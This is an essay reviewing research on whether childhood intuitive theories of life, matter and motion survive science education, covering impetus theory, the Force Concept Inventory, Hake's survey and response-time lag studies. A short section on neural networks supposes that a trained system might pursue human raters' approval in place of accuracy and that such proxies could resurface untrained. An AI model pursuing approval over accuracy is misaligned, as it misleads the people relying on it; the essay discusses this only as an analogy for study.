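# Do early intuitive theories survive later learning, and is this a useful analogy for AI training?

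## Intuitive theories and what may happen to them

An intuitive theory is a set of causal expectations about some part of the world, such as motion, life or matter, that a person forms before anyone teaches them the science of it. Psychologists also call these naive theories or folk theories. According to Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children’s Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, children build them from innate biases, firsthand experience and the teachings of the surrounding culture. Children use these theories much as scientists use theirs, to explain what has happened and predict what will happen next.

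For a long time, most researchers assumed that learning science replaces the childhood theory. Experiments since the mid-2000s have made that much less certain. Educated adults who would never claim that trees are lifeless or that air weighs nothing still show traces of both ideas when they have to answer quickly. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these traces, partly because they use the word "theory" differently. In *Bundles of Contradiction*, the psychologists Shtulman and Lombrozo use it to mean a network of causal and explanatory beliefs that works like a scientific theory, whether or not the person can state or would endorse those beliefs. By that definition, an adult can sincerely deny a theory and still have it, so asking people what they believe can't settle whether they have it.

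### Life and matter

Biologists define life by metabolism, the process by which an organism takes in energy and uses it to survive and reproduce. Preschoolers know almost nothing about metabolism and consider a thing alive if it seems to move by itself. They therefore count the sun and clouds as alive, but not trees and flowers. The same rule explains both what they wrongly include and what they wrongly leave out, which is a fair reason to call it a theory rather than a list of errors.

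Young and Shtulman tested 142 children aged 5 to 12 on statements that were either intuitive, where science and the child's intuitive theory give the same answer, or counterintuitive, where the answers differ. On both views, tigers need nutrients and forks do not. The answers differ for bacteria, which need nutrients but do not seem alive to a child, and for fire, which needs none but moves as if it were alive. Across the domains of life and matter combined, the children's accuracy was 18.5% higher on the intuitive statements.

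Children think of matter as whatever they can see or touch, whereas physicists define it as whatever consists of atoms. Children therefore don't count air as matter, and they deny that it has weight or takes up space. They do count shadows, echoes and heat, because they can perceive them. This theory lasts longer than the one about life, usually until early adolescence, when science classes introduce particles.

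*Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) describes a teacher who asks older elementary school children to imagine the weight of a pile of rice, then one grain, then half a grain, then half of that. Most of them agree that at some point the rice weighs 0 grams. The teacher then asks how a pile of 2 grams can consist of pieces that weigh nothing. If a child uses "weight" to mean how heavy something feels in the hand, "0 grams" is a good answer for the tiny piece, and the problem is with the child's concept of weight.

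### Adding facts and changing concepts

Most learning adds facts to concepts that a person already has. Psychologists call this knowledge enrichment, and they call revising the concepts themselves conceptual change. Shtulman (2014), in *Science v. Intuition*, illustrates the difference with the history of astronomy. Astronomers had inferred an eighth planet from disturbances in the orbit of Uranus, and when they observed Neptune in 1846, it fit their existing model of the solar system. Earlier astronomers had to change their thinking far more to accept that the planets circle the sun. They had to give up their ideas of what a planet is (a ball of otherworldly ether), what a star is and what makes planets move. For a pupil, memorising the names of the planets is similar to adding Neptune to the model, whereas understanding how the earth's motion produces the seasons requires conceptual change.

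Carey, a developmental psychologist, draws a sharper distinction between children's and adults' concepts. On Carey's account, a preschooler who insists that cars are alive means something different by "alive" than an adult does, and the belief is true in the child's sense of the word. Correcting it would then take more than telling the child a new fact about cars, because the child does not yet have the terms needed to state that fact.

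Concepts can change in several ways. One concept may split, as when older children tell apart the dead, the inanimate, the unreal and the nonexistent, which preschoolers group together as "not alive". Separate concepts may merge, as animal and plant do when the child forms the concept "living thing". A concept may also keep its name but get a new core, as when death changes from lying still to the breakdown of the body's machinery. Carey first estimated that children acquire this new biology at about age 10. Later work lowered the estimate to 7 or 8, though she holds that the average student does not complete all of these changes until well into the second decade of life. Carey thinks the preschooler's earlier theory is really a psychology, with animals as simplified people, while Frank Keil and others think it is already a biology of sorts.

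### Three views of what later learning does

Nobody argues about whether children change their minds. The argument is over what becomes of the old concepts afterwards.

**Replacement** is the view that intuitive theories cease to exist. Researchers have assumed this more often than they have defended it. Shtulman and Lombrozo point out that the leading models of conceptual change all imply it, since each describes the new concepts as transformations of the old ones. For example, if "not alive" has split into four concepts, the original concept is no longer there to think with. Young and Shtulman, who do not hold this view, compare replacement to remodelling a house, which erases the original floor plan.

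If scientific training replaces an early intuitive theory, nothing remains to conflict with the science. As *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) spells out, counterintuitive statements should then cause trained adults no more conflict than intuitive ones. Adults in a hurry may well make mistakes, but they should make about as many on "tigers need nutrients" as on "bacteria need nutrients".

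**Coexistence** is Shtulman and Lombrozo's view. They describe conceptual change as augmentation: the learner acquires the scientific theory, keeps the intuitive one, and can answer from either. They mean incompatible theories, which sort the same things into different categories, rather than compatible explanations, such as two contributing causes of one event. On this view, an adult answering in a hurry should be slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements, and the errors should lean towards the childhood answer, such as that cactuses are not alive or that rivers are. Psychologists have found a response-time lag in many areas of science, meaning that people take longer to judge counterintuitive statements than matched intuitive ones.

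**Fragments.** Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, doubts that learners start with a theory to keep or lose. In *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (2014), he describes naive physics as hundreds or thousands of small, loosely organised elements, which he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One is that more effort gets more result, and another is that when influences compete, the stronger one prevails. A p-prim works in some situations and fails in others, rather than being true or false, and the situation determines whether it comes to mind.

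diSessa's best case is a student he calls J, described in *A Friendly Introduction to “Knowledge in Pieces”* (2018). An interviewer asked J what happens when someone tosses a ball into the air. She gave the physicist's answer that only gravity acts on the ball once it has left the hand. Then the interviewer asked what happens at the peak of the toss. Gravity seems to be balanced by something there, and J began to look for a second force. She tried air resistance, then an upward force from the hand that gradually weakens. Within minutes she had talked herself into what many psychologists call the impetus theory, the belief that a moving object carries an internal force that runs out. Over four more sessions the interviewer criticised this account and finally taught her the correct one on a computer. J then explained the toss perfectly. But when the interviewer asked her to leave out an incidental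 point about energy, she went back to two forces. She felt that both explanations were really the same.

Another student, K, began with the two-force explanation, dropped it under similar questioning, gave reasons for the change and never returned to it. If a test had scored only first answers, J would have seemed to be the one who understood physics.

If diSessa's account is right, hurried adults should make errors that depend on the cues in a question rather than on its domain. Rewording the question or changing the picture should make the childlike answer appear or disappear. Training might even make some cues more misleading. diSessa cites an experiment in which Dufresne and colleagues showed university students simulations of a ball rolling along a track with a dip in it and asked which motion looked real. Engineering students preferred the correct one. When a second ball rolled alongside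 on a level track, they switched to a motion that nobody had at first found realistic, and did much worse than social science students. diSessa's explanation is that engineers have learned to value things balancing out before learning exactly what balances.

Defenders of coherent theories reply that naive physics starts out as a fairly coherent framework and fragments later, as learners absorb bits of science into it (Vosniadou and Skopeliti, 2013). Shtulman and Lombrozo likewise warn that inconsistent answers from someone with schooling could come from two competing theories, each coherent on its own, and they recommend studying genuine novices. This weakens the evidence from J, who clearly knew some physics before the interview. Her case still counts for something, because she seems to have assembled her second account on the spot, which would be odd if she were drawing on a stored theory.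 The disagreement is also smaller than it can sound, since it is about how systematic children's ideas are, and diSessa grants that no one thinks children are completely unsystematic.

A response-time lag is evidence against complete replacement, but fragments could cause it as easily as a surviving theory could. An incomplete replacement could also cause it, which Shtulman and Lombrozo compare to abandoning the repainting of a house halfway through. They doubt this explanation, partly because experts show the conflict too, but they concede that speed and accuracy are only indirect evidence for coexistence. To tell a theory from fragments, one would want to know whether the same person errs in the same direction across many items and wordings, which an average lag does not show.

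### Three states that look alike

Suppose an adult with two seconds to answer denies that coral is alive. At least three histories could lie behind the mistake.

The adult may never have learned the science, even after being taught it. Shtulman and Valcarcel note that many high school students never make the conceptual change in mechanics or evolution, and Shtulman and Young (2019), in *Why Do Logically Incompatible Beliefs Seem Psychologically Compatible?*, cite polls in which millions of people believe that atoms are smaller than electrons. Such a person will be wrong about coral however long they have to answer. They also have no reason to answer slowly, since they have only one answer available.

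Or the adult may have learned the science and kept the old theory. In that case, the adult should answer correctly without time pressure, but when rushed should make both kinds of childhood mistake, such as judging that coral is not alive and that the sun is.

The third possibility is that the adult learned the science and has no rival theory in the way, but has trouble retrieving what they know. People forget things they seldom use, and few adults have thought about coral since school. Expertise is an imperfect control for this. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (2023), Shtulman and Young remark that a biologist who works on reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else does. Matching the wording of statements is also an imperfect control. "Bubbles have weight" and "bricks have weight" are equally easy to read, but people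 have had practice only with the second, from a lifetime of lifting things.

If people only had trouble retrieving the science, they should also be slow on neglected scientific facts that contradict no intuition, and their errors should scatter rather than lean towards the childhood answer. But errors that lean that way are limited evidence that the childhood theory survived, because a person who cannot recall the answer in time may rely on something easy to check, such as whether the thing moves, and so give the child's answer without a stored theory. Both explanations can also be true at once. Shtulman and Young think counterintuitive science is hard to access because an older interpretation competes with it, which would mean that the surviving theory causes the retrieval trouble.

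### Neural networks and proxies

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. The training procedure then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves it slightly that way. In the simplest version the rule is $w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \partial L / \partial w$, where $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. After many thousands or millions of these steps, the network becomes good at the task, although no programmer has written down how to do it. Later steps keep adjusting the same weights that store what the network learned early. The procedure has no separate step for deleting an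 earlier solution, and in this simple form nothing protects one.

A proxy is a feature or goal that correlated with success during training but is not what the designers meant to instil. If a network learns to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass, grass is a proxy for cows, and one that is easy to learn. Similarly, a system rewarded whenever human raters approve of its answers might come to pursue approval when the designers wanted accuracy. The child's rule that living things move is somewhat similar, since it comes early, works well for animals and fails in cases that turn up later. If the designers then add photographs of cows on beaches, training might remove the grass rule, or it might leave the rule in place and build something on top that overrides it. The loss could be equally low in both cases. But if the rule is still there, it might return in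 conditions that training never covered, much as the childhood theory seems to return in adults who have to hurry.

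## Naive physics before and after physics courses

Introductory physics courses are a convenient place to study how teaching affects an intuitive theory, because students arrive with ideas about motion and a teacher can ask them the same questions in the first week and the last. One such idea is the impetus theory, the belief that a moving object has an internal force that runs out, which the student J talked herself into during her interview. Medieval scholars held a version of it. Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, call it perhaps the student idea about forces that researchers cite most.

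### A tossed coin and a curved tube

Suppose someone tosses a coin straight up at 5 metres per second, and ignore the air. According to Newton's laws, the only force on the coin once it leaves the hand is its weight, which points down even while the coin is rising. Because force equals mass times acceleration, the weight changes the coin's velocity at a steady rate, $v = v_0 - gt$, where $v_0$ is the speed at release and $g$ is about 10 metres per second per second. The coin slows from the moment of release, stops after half a second at a height of 1.25 metres, and comes down. The force on it is the same at the top as during the rest of the flight.

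According to the impetus theory, a tossed coin carries an upward force from the hand while its weight pulls it down. The coin rises while the upward force is stronger, stops for an instant when the two forces balance, and falls once the upward force has faded further. This matches the coin's visible path, so tossing coins is unlikely to make anyone doubt the theory. But it gets the acceleration wrong, because a net upward force would make the rising coin speed up, and the coin actually slows down the whole way up. People who hold the impetus theory see no contradiction because they take force to be proportional to velocity ($F \propto v$), whereas in Newton's theory it is proportional to the rate of change of velocity ($F \propto dv/dt$).

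The two theories predict different paths for a ball shot through a C-shaped tube lying flat on a table. Inside the tube, the wall keeps pushing the ball sideways, which makes it turn. At the exit the push stops, so by Newton's laws the ball rolls straight ahead in the direction it was moving as it left. If the ball has picked up a curved impetus from the tube, it should keep curving for a while and straighten out as the impetus fades. Researchers can see which theory a person's prediction fits by asking them to draw the path.

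### What students drew

In 1980 the psychologists McCloskey, Caramazza and Green published a study that asked university students to draw the paths of moving balls. Over half of the students, including many who had taken physics, made striking errors on at least some of the problems. According to *Naive physics*, a Christian Science Monitor report from the time, 33% wrongly drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% for one leaving a spiral tube, and 30% for a ball whirled on a string that breaks. In interviews, students explained the curve by a "momentum" that the ball had acquired and would gradually lose.

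Of the 47 participants, 32 had taken a physics course at school or college. Those with no physics made the most errors and those with college physics the fewest. Teaching may have reduced the errors, but the groups were made up of different people, and students who choose college physics may have drawn straighter lines to begin with.

In a study published in 1982, John Clement asked engineering students to draw the forces on a tossed coin. Of those who had finished a mechanics course, 75% drew an upward arrow on the coin as it rose. When interviewers asked about the arrow, students called it "the force of the throw" or something similar. Clement found it "rather disturbing" that so many still believed in this force after the course.

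These percentages have shaped how physics teachers think about their students, but they may be out of date. Robertson and colleagues put slightly modified versions of the old questions to students at six American universities after the relevant teaching. The coin question was answered by 644 students, the tube question by 214 and a question about a pendulum by 429. Even though the researchers counted any drawing that either of two coders thought showed impetus, the rates were below the original ones on every question. They also varied a lot between courses. On the pendulum question, 63% of students in an earlier study drew a force along the direction of motion. Robertson and colleagues found only 14.5%, even when they counted every horizontal arrow in either direction.

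They can't say why. Perhaps fewer students now start out with the idea, or teaching has improved, since all of these courses drew on research into students' misconceptions. They also checked what students meant by their arrows and found that about three quarters of the impetus-like arrows had labels to match. The rest might stand for something else, such as velocity, which would be more a mistake about notation than about motion. Their sample probably had too many wealthy students to represent the country, but it still shows that a mechanics course need not leave most students drawing impetus-like arrows.

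### The Force Concept Inventory and Hake's survey

Measuring how much a course changes students' beliefs requires testing the same class before and after it. Halloun and Hestenes did this at Arizona State University in the early 1980s and concluded that conventional teaching changed students' common-sense beliefs only slightly, whichever of four professors lectured. *Force concept inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) then presented the test that became standard.

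The Force Concept Inventory has 30 multiple-choice questions that someone who has never studied physics can understand. Each question has five options. The test's designers took the wrong options from interviews with students, so a student with an intuitive theory will usually find an option that matches it. The appendix to *Dominant misconceptions and alluvial flows between Engineering and Physical Science students* (2024) groups the wrong options by the idea behind them, such as impetus supplied by a hit, impetus that dissipates and circular impetus. Random guessing gives an average score of 20%. A student who understands the questions but never reasons as Newton did may score lower, because the wrong options are so attractive.

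The test may not measure quite the same thing everywhere. Naylor, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 in Johannesburg. On 14 of the 30 questions, the two groups had clearly different chances of answering correctly, even among students whose skills the statistical model estimated to be the same. Most of these questions were about force and motion or contact forces. Error rates from American classrooms are therefore an unreliable guide to people in general.

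Richard Hake's *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998), the largest early comparison of teaching methods, covers 6,542 students in 62 high school, college and university courses. The students took the inventory or the Halloun and Hestenes test that preceded it. Fourteen of the courses were traditional, meaning they relied on lectures, recipe-style laboratory work and exams with standard problems. The other 48 made substantial use of what Hake called interactive engagement, in which students work through ideas and get immediate feedback from classmates or teachers.

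Classes that start with high scores have less room to improve, so Hake divided the improvement by the most the class could have gained. With scores in per cent, the normalized gain is

$$\langle g \rangle = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{100 - \text{pre}}$$

where "pre" and "post" are the class averages before and after the course. The traditional courses averaged 0.23 and the interactive ones 0.48. A class that began at 40% would typically finish at about 54% after a traditional course and about 69% after an interactive one. All 14 traditional courses fell below 0.3. No course of either kind got above 0.7.

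Hake asked for the data at talks and on mailing lists, and he acknowledged that this favours courses with good results. Teachers also chose their own methods, so those who changed their teaching may have been better teachers anyway. However, *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in results published between 1995 and 2014 for about 50,000 students.

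More recent work has mostly stopped using lectures as the comparison. *Relative benefits of different active learning methods to conceptual physics learning* (Sundstrom, Gambrell and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,642 students through 26 courses that used one of four established interactive methods. It measured improvement as an effect size, roughly the rise in the average score divided by the spread of the scores. The effect size ranged from 0.58 for Peer Instruction, where students discuss and vote on questions during a lecture, to 1.24 for SCALE-UP, where small groups solve problems and do experiments for most of the class. The study had no lecture group, so it can't update Hake's contrast, but it suggests that how a course is taught still makes a large difference to what students answer at the end.

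### What a wrong answer leaves open

Hake's 0.23 may reflect how strongly the impetus theory persists, but it may equally reflect how few students ever learned Newtonian mechanics. Someone who believes that learning replaces the old theory can accept every number so far and say that, for students who still draw the upward arrow in the last week of term, the replacement never happened. Some of these students can solve the standard exercises, but that doesn't show they learned Newtonian mechanics, because a student can put numbers into $F = ma$ without having changed their idea of what a force is.

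Correct answers also don't show whether the impetus theory survives. Students have time to think when they take the inventory, so a student who picks the Newtonian option may have lost the impetus theory or may have considered and rejected it. Even a rise from 40% to 100% would therefore be compatible with coexistence, and the lower impetus rates in Robertson and colleagues' sample are not evidence against it. A score that stays at 40% is likewise compatible with replacement.

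Class averages make the problem a little worse. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) cites the physicist Lei Bao's result that the gain calculated from class averages generally differs from the average of the students' own gains. Suppose one student in a class of two goes from 20% to 60% and the other stays at 80%. Their own gains are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, but the class gain is 0.4. Scores can also miss learning altogether. Walter and Smith (2021) looked at which options students with a given total score tend to choose, and found that the pattern shifted after teaching even among students whose scores had barely changed. Those students had come to think about the questions differently, even though a gain near zero would suggest they had not.

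Another difficulty is that the curved-tube error may not be especially childlike. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. The preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, and the school-aged children did worse. Most of the school-aged children had presumably never had a mechanics lesson, so their curved paths could still come from an intuitive theory. But if so, they seem to have formed that theory during their school years, and an adult who draws a curve has not simply kept what they believed at four.

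People also draw curved paths that they would not accept if they saw a ball move along them. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) found that adults judged possible paths better when they saw the ball moving than when they saw still pictures. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball coming out of the tube. The wording of the problem also matters. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander found that people were less likely to predict a curve for water leaving a curved hose than for a ball leaving a curved tube, although the physics is the same.

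diSessa's account of naive physics as a collection of fragments fits the hose result well, since familiar hoses would bring a different fragment to mind. Another possibility is that people have sound expectations about moving objects and poor theories about them. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued for keeping these apart in a comment on De Cruz's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* (2009). On his view, where someone stands to catch a ball reveals their intuition, while a question on paper usually gets a theory, and often one that the person has just improvised. Smith, in *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, likewise found that people's accuracy about objects in flight depends on how an experimenter tests it. If that is right, a drawing of a curved path is weak evidence that the person had an impetus theory before anyone handed them the pencil.

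### Physicists' memory for moving objects

Researchers can rule out the possibility that participants never learned the science by testing people who certainly did. In 2001, Maria Kozhevnikov and Mary Hegarty compared what people with physics expertise said about motion with how they remembered it. Participants answered questions about how objects move. They also watched an object travel and then vanish, and had to recall where it was when it vanished.

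People usually remember a moving object as slightly further along than it was, an error called representational momentum. This error alone can't distinguish impetus theory from Newtonian physics, because in Newtonian physics an object with no force on it also keeps moving. Kozhevnikov and Hegarty therefore used the object's size, because the two theories make different predictions about its effect. In impetus theory, a large, heavy object loses its upward motion sooner than a small, light one, so people should expect the small one to get further. In Newtonian physics, size makes no difference to a rising object in a vacuum, and in air the smaller of two objects made of the same material slows down faster.

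The experts knew this when asked directly, but their memory errors followed the impetus theory. Kozhevnikov and Hegarty concluded that impetus works as a heuristic, a quick rule people use by default to anticipate motion, and that learning physics does not remove it. This is much closer to evidence for coexistence than anything in Hake's survey, because the same person gives the Newtonian answer and makes the impetus error.

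The rival explanation is that the error comes from vision rather than from a theory of motion. When someone follows a moving object that suddenly disappears, their eyes may keep moving briefly and carry the fading image along. Dirk Kerzel argued in 2000 that this explains why people misplace the final position of a moving target. De Sá Teixeira, Kerzel and colleagues (2017), in *A novel dissociation between representational momentum and representational gravity through response modality*, added that the forward error, and a similar error in the direction of gravity, depend on how people indicate the position. A belief about motion should not depend on whether someone points or uses a mouse.

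Kozhevnikov and Hegarty's conclusion depends on the effect of size, which eye movements explain less easily than they explain the forward shift. But a large object also looks different from a small one, so people may track it or judge its position differently for reasons unrelated to weight. The experiments on catching and watching raise another doubt. If ordinary people see and catch more accurately than they reason, it is odd to treat an error in visual memory as a trace of their reasoning. The visual system may have its own rough way of anticipating motion, which physics lessons do not change and which is separate from the theory that students write down. White (2012), in *The impetus theory in judgments about object motion*, reopens the question of whether even explicit judgments reveal such a theory.

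The physicists' errors therefore show that expertise leaves some expectations about motion unchanged, but they do not show that the physicists still hold the theory they would once have stated in words. Testing for that theory would require asking them explicit questions and giving them little time to correct themselves, as psychologists do with timed true-or-false statements.

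## Slower answers to counterintuitive statements

Someone who knows that air is matter may still take longer to agree that "air is composed of matter" than that "rocks are composed of matter". On the coexistence view, the delay comes from the childhood theory of matter, which conflicts with the scientific answer about air but not about rocks. But air differs from rocks in other ways too, so the delay supports this view only to the extent that the study controls for those differences.

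### Two hundred true-or-false statements

Shtulman and Valcarcel designed a statement-verification task that several later studies have adapted. They wrote 200 statements, 20 in each of ten domains: astronomy, evolution, fractions, germs, inheritance, matter, mechanics, physiology, thermodynamics and waves. The statements came in sets of four, which applied the same phrase or relation to different things. One set was about what counts as matter:

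| Statement | Intuitive theory | Science | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks are composed of matter | True | True | Intuitive |
| Numbers are composed of matter | False | False | Intuitive |
| Fire is composed of matter | True | False | Counterintuitive |
| Air is composed of matter | False | True | Counterintuitive |

Because all four statements use the same phrase, any awkwardness in its wording should slow people equally on each. Including both true and false counterintuitive statements also helps rule out a mere reluctance to answer "true", which should slow people on the statement about air but not the one about fire. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the same statements to new participants and found a lag for both kinds, averaging 0.55 seconds for true statements and 0.40 seconds for false ones.

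Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) tested 65 undergraduates who had taken an average of 2.2 college courses in science and mathematics. They told the students to answer as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy, but set no deadline. The students took almost four seconds per statement on average, which is long enough to read six words and reconsider a first impression. Any lag in these results therefore comes from people who could have taken longer.

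The students did better on intuitive statements in every domain:

| Domain | Correct on intuitive statements | Correct on counterintuitive statements | Lag in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 600 |
| Germs | 90% | 69% | 256 |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 102 (not significant) |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 404 |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 518 |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 243 |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 172 |
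| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 151 (not significant) |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 560 |
| Waves | 81% | 59% | 374 |

The ten lags average 338 milliseconds, about a tenth of the time the students took to respond to an intuitive statement. Mistakes do not explain the lags, because when Shtulman and Valcarcel looked only at correct answers, the eight significant lags remained and the lag for mechanics became significant too.

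The lags for evolution and mechanics are still hard to interpret, because the students got only about half of the counterintuitive statements right, which is about what they would get by guessing. Some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and a guess doesn't show that a student knew the science, let alone that it conflicted with an older theory. The results for physiology and fractions are more useful, since most students knew those answers.

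Some of the scoring is also debatable. A student who knows that a flame consists of hot gas and glowing soot has a scientific reason to hesitate before denying that fire is matter. A few doubtful statements among the 100 counterintuitive ones won't matter much, but unambiguous statements are probably harder to write when they contradict intuition than when they agree with it. If so, the counterintuitive half of the test contains more doubtful statements, which add to the lag.

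Shtulman and Valcarcel published a larger study, of 150 students, in 2012. According to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*, the students took almost half a second longer on counterintuitive statements. Shtulman and Harrington add that 86% of the study's 50 concepts and virtually all of its participants showed signs of conflict. The conflict therefore could not have come from only a few stubborn misconceptions or a few confused students.

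The size of the lag depends heavily on the task. Shtulman and Young grouped statements by phrase, so a participant might judge 80 statements in a row about whether something has weight. People then had to read little more than the name of the thing, and their correct answers took about a second. The lag shrank to about 120 milliseconds, but that was still 13% of the time they took to judge an intuitive statement. A lag of half a second in one study and a tenth of a second in another may therefore reflect about the same difficulty.

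### Plants, sinking balls and fractions

In an earlier experiment, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009, *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*) showed college students single words in quick succession and asked whether each named a living or nonliving thing. Some words named plants or animals. Others named nonliving things, such as brooms, boulders, trucks and rivers (examples from Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*), so the experimenters could compare moving things with still ones and natural things with manufactured ones.

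The students were slower and less accurate on plants than on animals. Among nonliving things, they had more trouble with moving things than still ones, and with natural things than manufactured ones. Partly equating life with movement would explain the trouble with plants and rivers, but not with boulders, which are as still as brooms. Young children also tend to attribute life to natural nonliving things, so the trouble with boulders does look childlike. But explaining it requires another rule besides "living things move", and a loose set of cues would explain the whole pattern about as well as a single theory of life.

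People differ consistently in how much difficulty they have judging plants to be alive. In *Individual differences in animacy cognition are reliable and externally valid* (Rissman and Liu, 2025), 169 Americans judged in two sessions whether the things named by various words were alive. People with a large gap between animals and plants in the first session usually had one in the second ($r = 0.87$, where 1 is a perfect match). The size of the gap also predicted attitudes, such as whether people thought humans have the right to extract natural resources. This link makes it less likely that the gap only reflects how easily people read the words, though it doesn't show where the gap comes from.

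Slower answers could also come from differences in typicality, which have nothing to do with childhood. Animals are more typical examples of living things than plants are, and people generally classify typical members of a category faster. For example, they confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a goose is, even though they never believed that geese are not birds. They may confirm that a tiger is alive faster than that an orchid is for the same reason.

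Potvin and colleagues used a task without sentences. As Shtulman and Young describe it, adults see two balls and judge which is more likely to float. When a wooden ball and a lead ball are the same size, they choose the wooden one. They also choose the wooden ball when it is large and the lead ball is small, but they take reliably longer. An association between wood and floating can't explain the delay, because the materials are the same in both cases. Some of the extra time might be spent noticing that the sizes differ. A small wooden ball next to a large lead one is a stricter comparison, because the sizes also differ there but judging by size gives the correct answer.

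Fractions produced the longest lag in the 2011 report, and they are a case of whole-number bias, the tendency to treat the parts of a fraction as ordinary whole numbers. Someone with this bias will correctly accept "12/13 is greater than 1/13", because 12 is greater than 1. The same person will want to reject "1/13 is greater than 1/30", because 30 is greater than 13. But these two comparisons differ in another way. When two fractions have the same denominator, the one with the larger numerator is larger. When both numerators are 1, the order is reversed:

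$$\frac{1}{a} > \frac{1}{b} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad a < b$$

Remembering to reverse the order is an extra step even for someone who has never been tempted to treat 1/30 as the larger number. Only some of the fraction statements were about order, so the extra step may explain little of the 600 milliseconds. But it does make fractions a poor leading example of a surviving childhood theory, and it matters for interpreting Shtulman's results with older people.

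### Older adults

If intuitive theories fade with disuse, the lag should be smaller in people who learned the science long ago. Shtulman and Valcarcel drew the same prediction from the psychologist Ohlsson's model, in which an old theory and a new one compete and the more useful one gradually wins. Shtulman and Harrington tested this prediction by giving the 200 statements to 104 students (average age 19.6) and 48 older adults (average age 65.1). The older adults had had more than four extra decades to forget their childhood theories and had taken more college courses in mathematics and science (6.5 on average, against 3.6).

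The two groups were about equally accurate, but the lag averaged 0.36 seconds in the students and 0.69 seconds in the older adults. Fading would produce the opposite pattern. The evidence is weak, though, partly because the older adults were slower overall, averaging 5.56 seconds per statement against the students' 3.67, and slower people will also have longer lags. As a share of the time each group took on intuitive statements, the lag was about 10% for the students and 16% for the older adults, a smaller difference than the near-doubling in seconds.

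Fractions account for a good part of what remains. The older adults took 2.11 seconds longer over counterintuitive fraction statements than over intuitive ones, and their lag was under a second in every other domain. Across the other nine domains, the average lag was 0.31 seconds for the students and 0.54 for the older adults, or about 9% and 12% of the time they took over intuitive statements. Four decades without fraction exercises may explain the older adults' fraction result better than a lasting belief that 1/30 is larger than 1/13. The older adults had the longer lag in every domain except genetics, but the difference between the age groups was statistically significant only for evolution, fractions, matter and physiology.

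The older adults may also have been more careful. Their accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones. The students' gap was 18 points, and one might expect a slightly smaller gap from people who stop to check. Older adults may also find it harder to hold back a first answer. Because they were born more than 40 years before the students, they went to different schools and learned from different textbooks. These explanations don't require their intuitive theories to have grown stronger, but it would be hard to argue from these results that the theories had faded.

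The 2011 report seems at first to point the other way, because Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that a theory has less influence if a person gave it up long ago. They had divided their domains into those where people usually outgrow the intuitive theory in the first decade of life (fractions, germs, inheritance, matter and physiology) and those where they outgrow it later. The accuracy gap was 19 percentage points in the early group and 23 in the late group.

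The response times don't support this. The report's text gives a lag of 375 milliseconds for the early domains and 507 for the late ones, but its figures for individual domains average 376 and 300, which reverses the order. Shtulman and Harrington's students also had a slightly longer lag in the early domains (0.41 seconds against 0.32), but the two averages are nearly equal when fractions are excluded.

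The remaining difference, in accuracy, may only mean that students know less about the late subjects. In mechanics and evolution, many of them may never have given up the intuitive theory. The older adults' longer lag and the students' smaller accuracy gap in the early domains therefore don't really contradict each other, since the lag is about how long ago people learned the science and the accuracy gap probably has more to do with how well they learned it.

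### Scientists outside their specialities

Professional scientists are a better test than older adults because they certainly learned some science and have kept using it. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill repeated their experiment with biology professors from Yale and Johns Hopkins who had taught college for an average of 25 years. The professors were still slower and less accurate on plants than on animals, though their gap was smaller than the students'. On nonliving things, their pattern did not differ from the students'.

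Of the 48 older adults in Shtulman and Harrington's study, ten were science professors, eleven were humanities professors and 27 were not professors. The science professors were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones, compared with 13 points for the humanities professors and 20 for the non-professors. The science professors also slowed down the least on counterintuitive statements, by 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 for the humanities professors and 0.72 for the non-professors.

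Shtulman and Harrington found no statistically reliable difference between these lags and concluded that scientists are no more immune to the conflict than other people. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten professors, because a lag shorter by a quarter of a second or more could well be a real benefit of expertise that the study was too small to confirm. The result does suggest that decades of scientific work had not removed the lag.

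But the professors were not experts on most of the statements. They came from biology, chemistry, geology, kinesiology, psychology and physics, and all of them judged statements from all ten domains. Physicists, for example, judged statements about what makes people ill, and psychologists judged statements about which colours of light a red object absorbs. None of the professors came from a mathematics department, so their answers about fractions can't show whether whole-number bias survives in mathematicians. Shtulman and Young, one of whom ran the study, later raised this mismatch as an important caveat to both this study and the study of biology professors.

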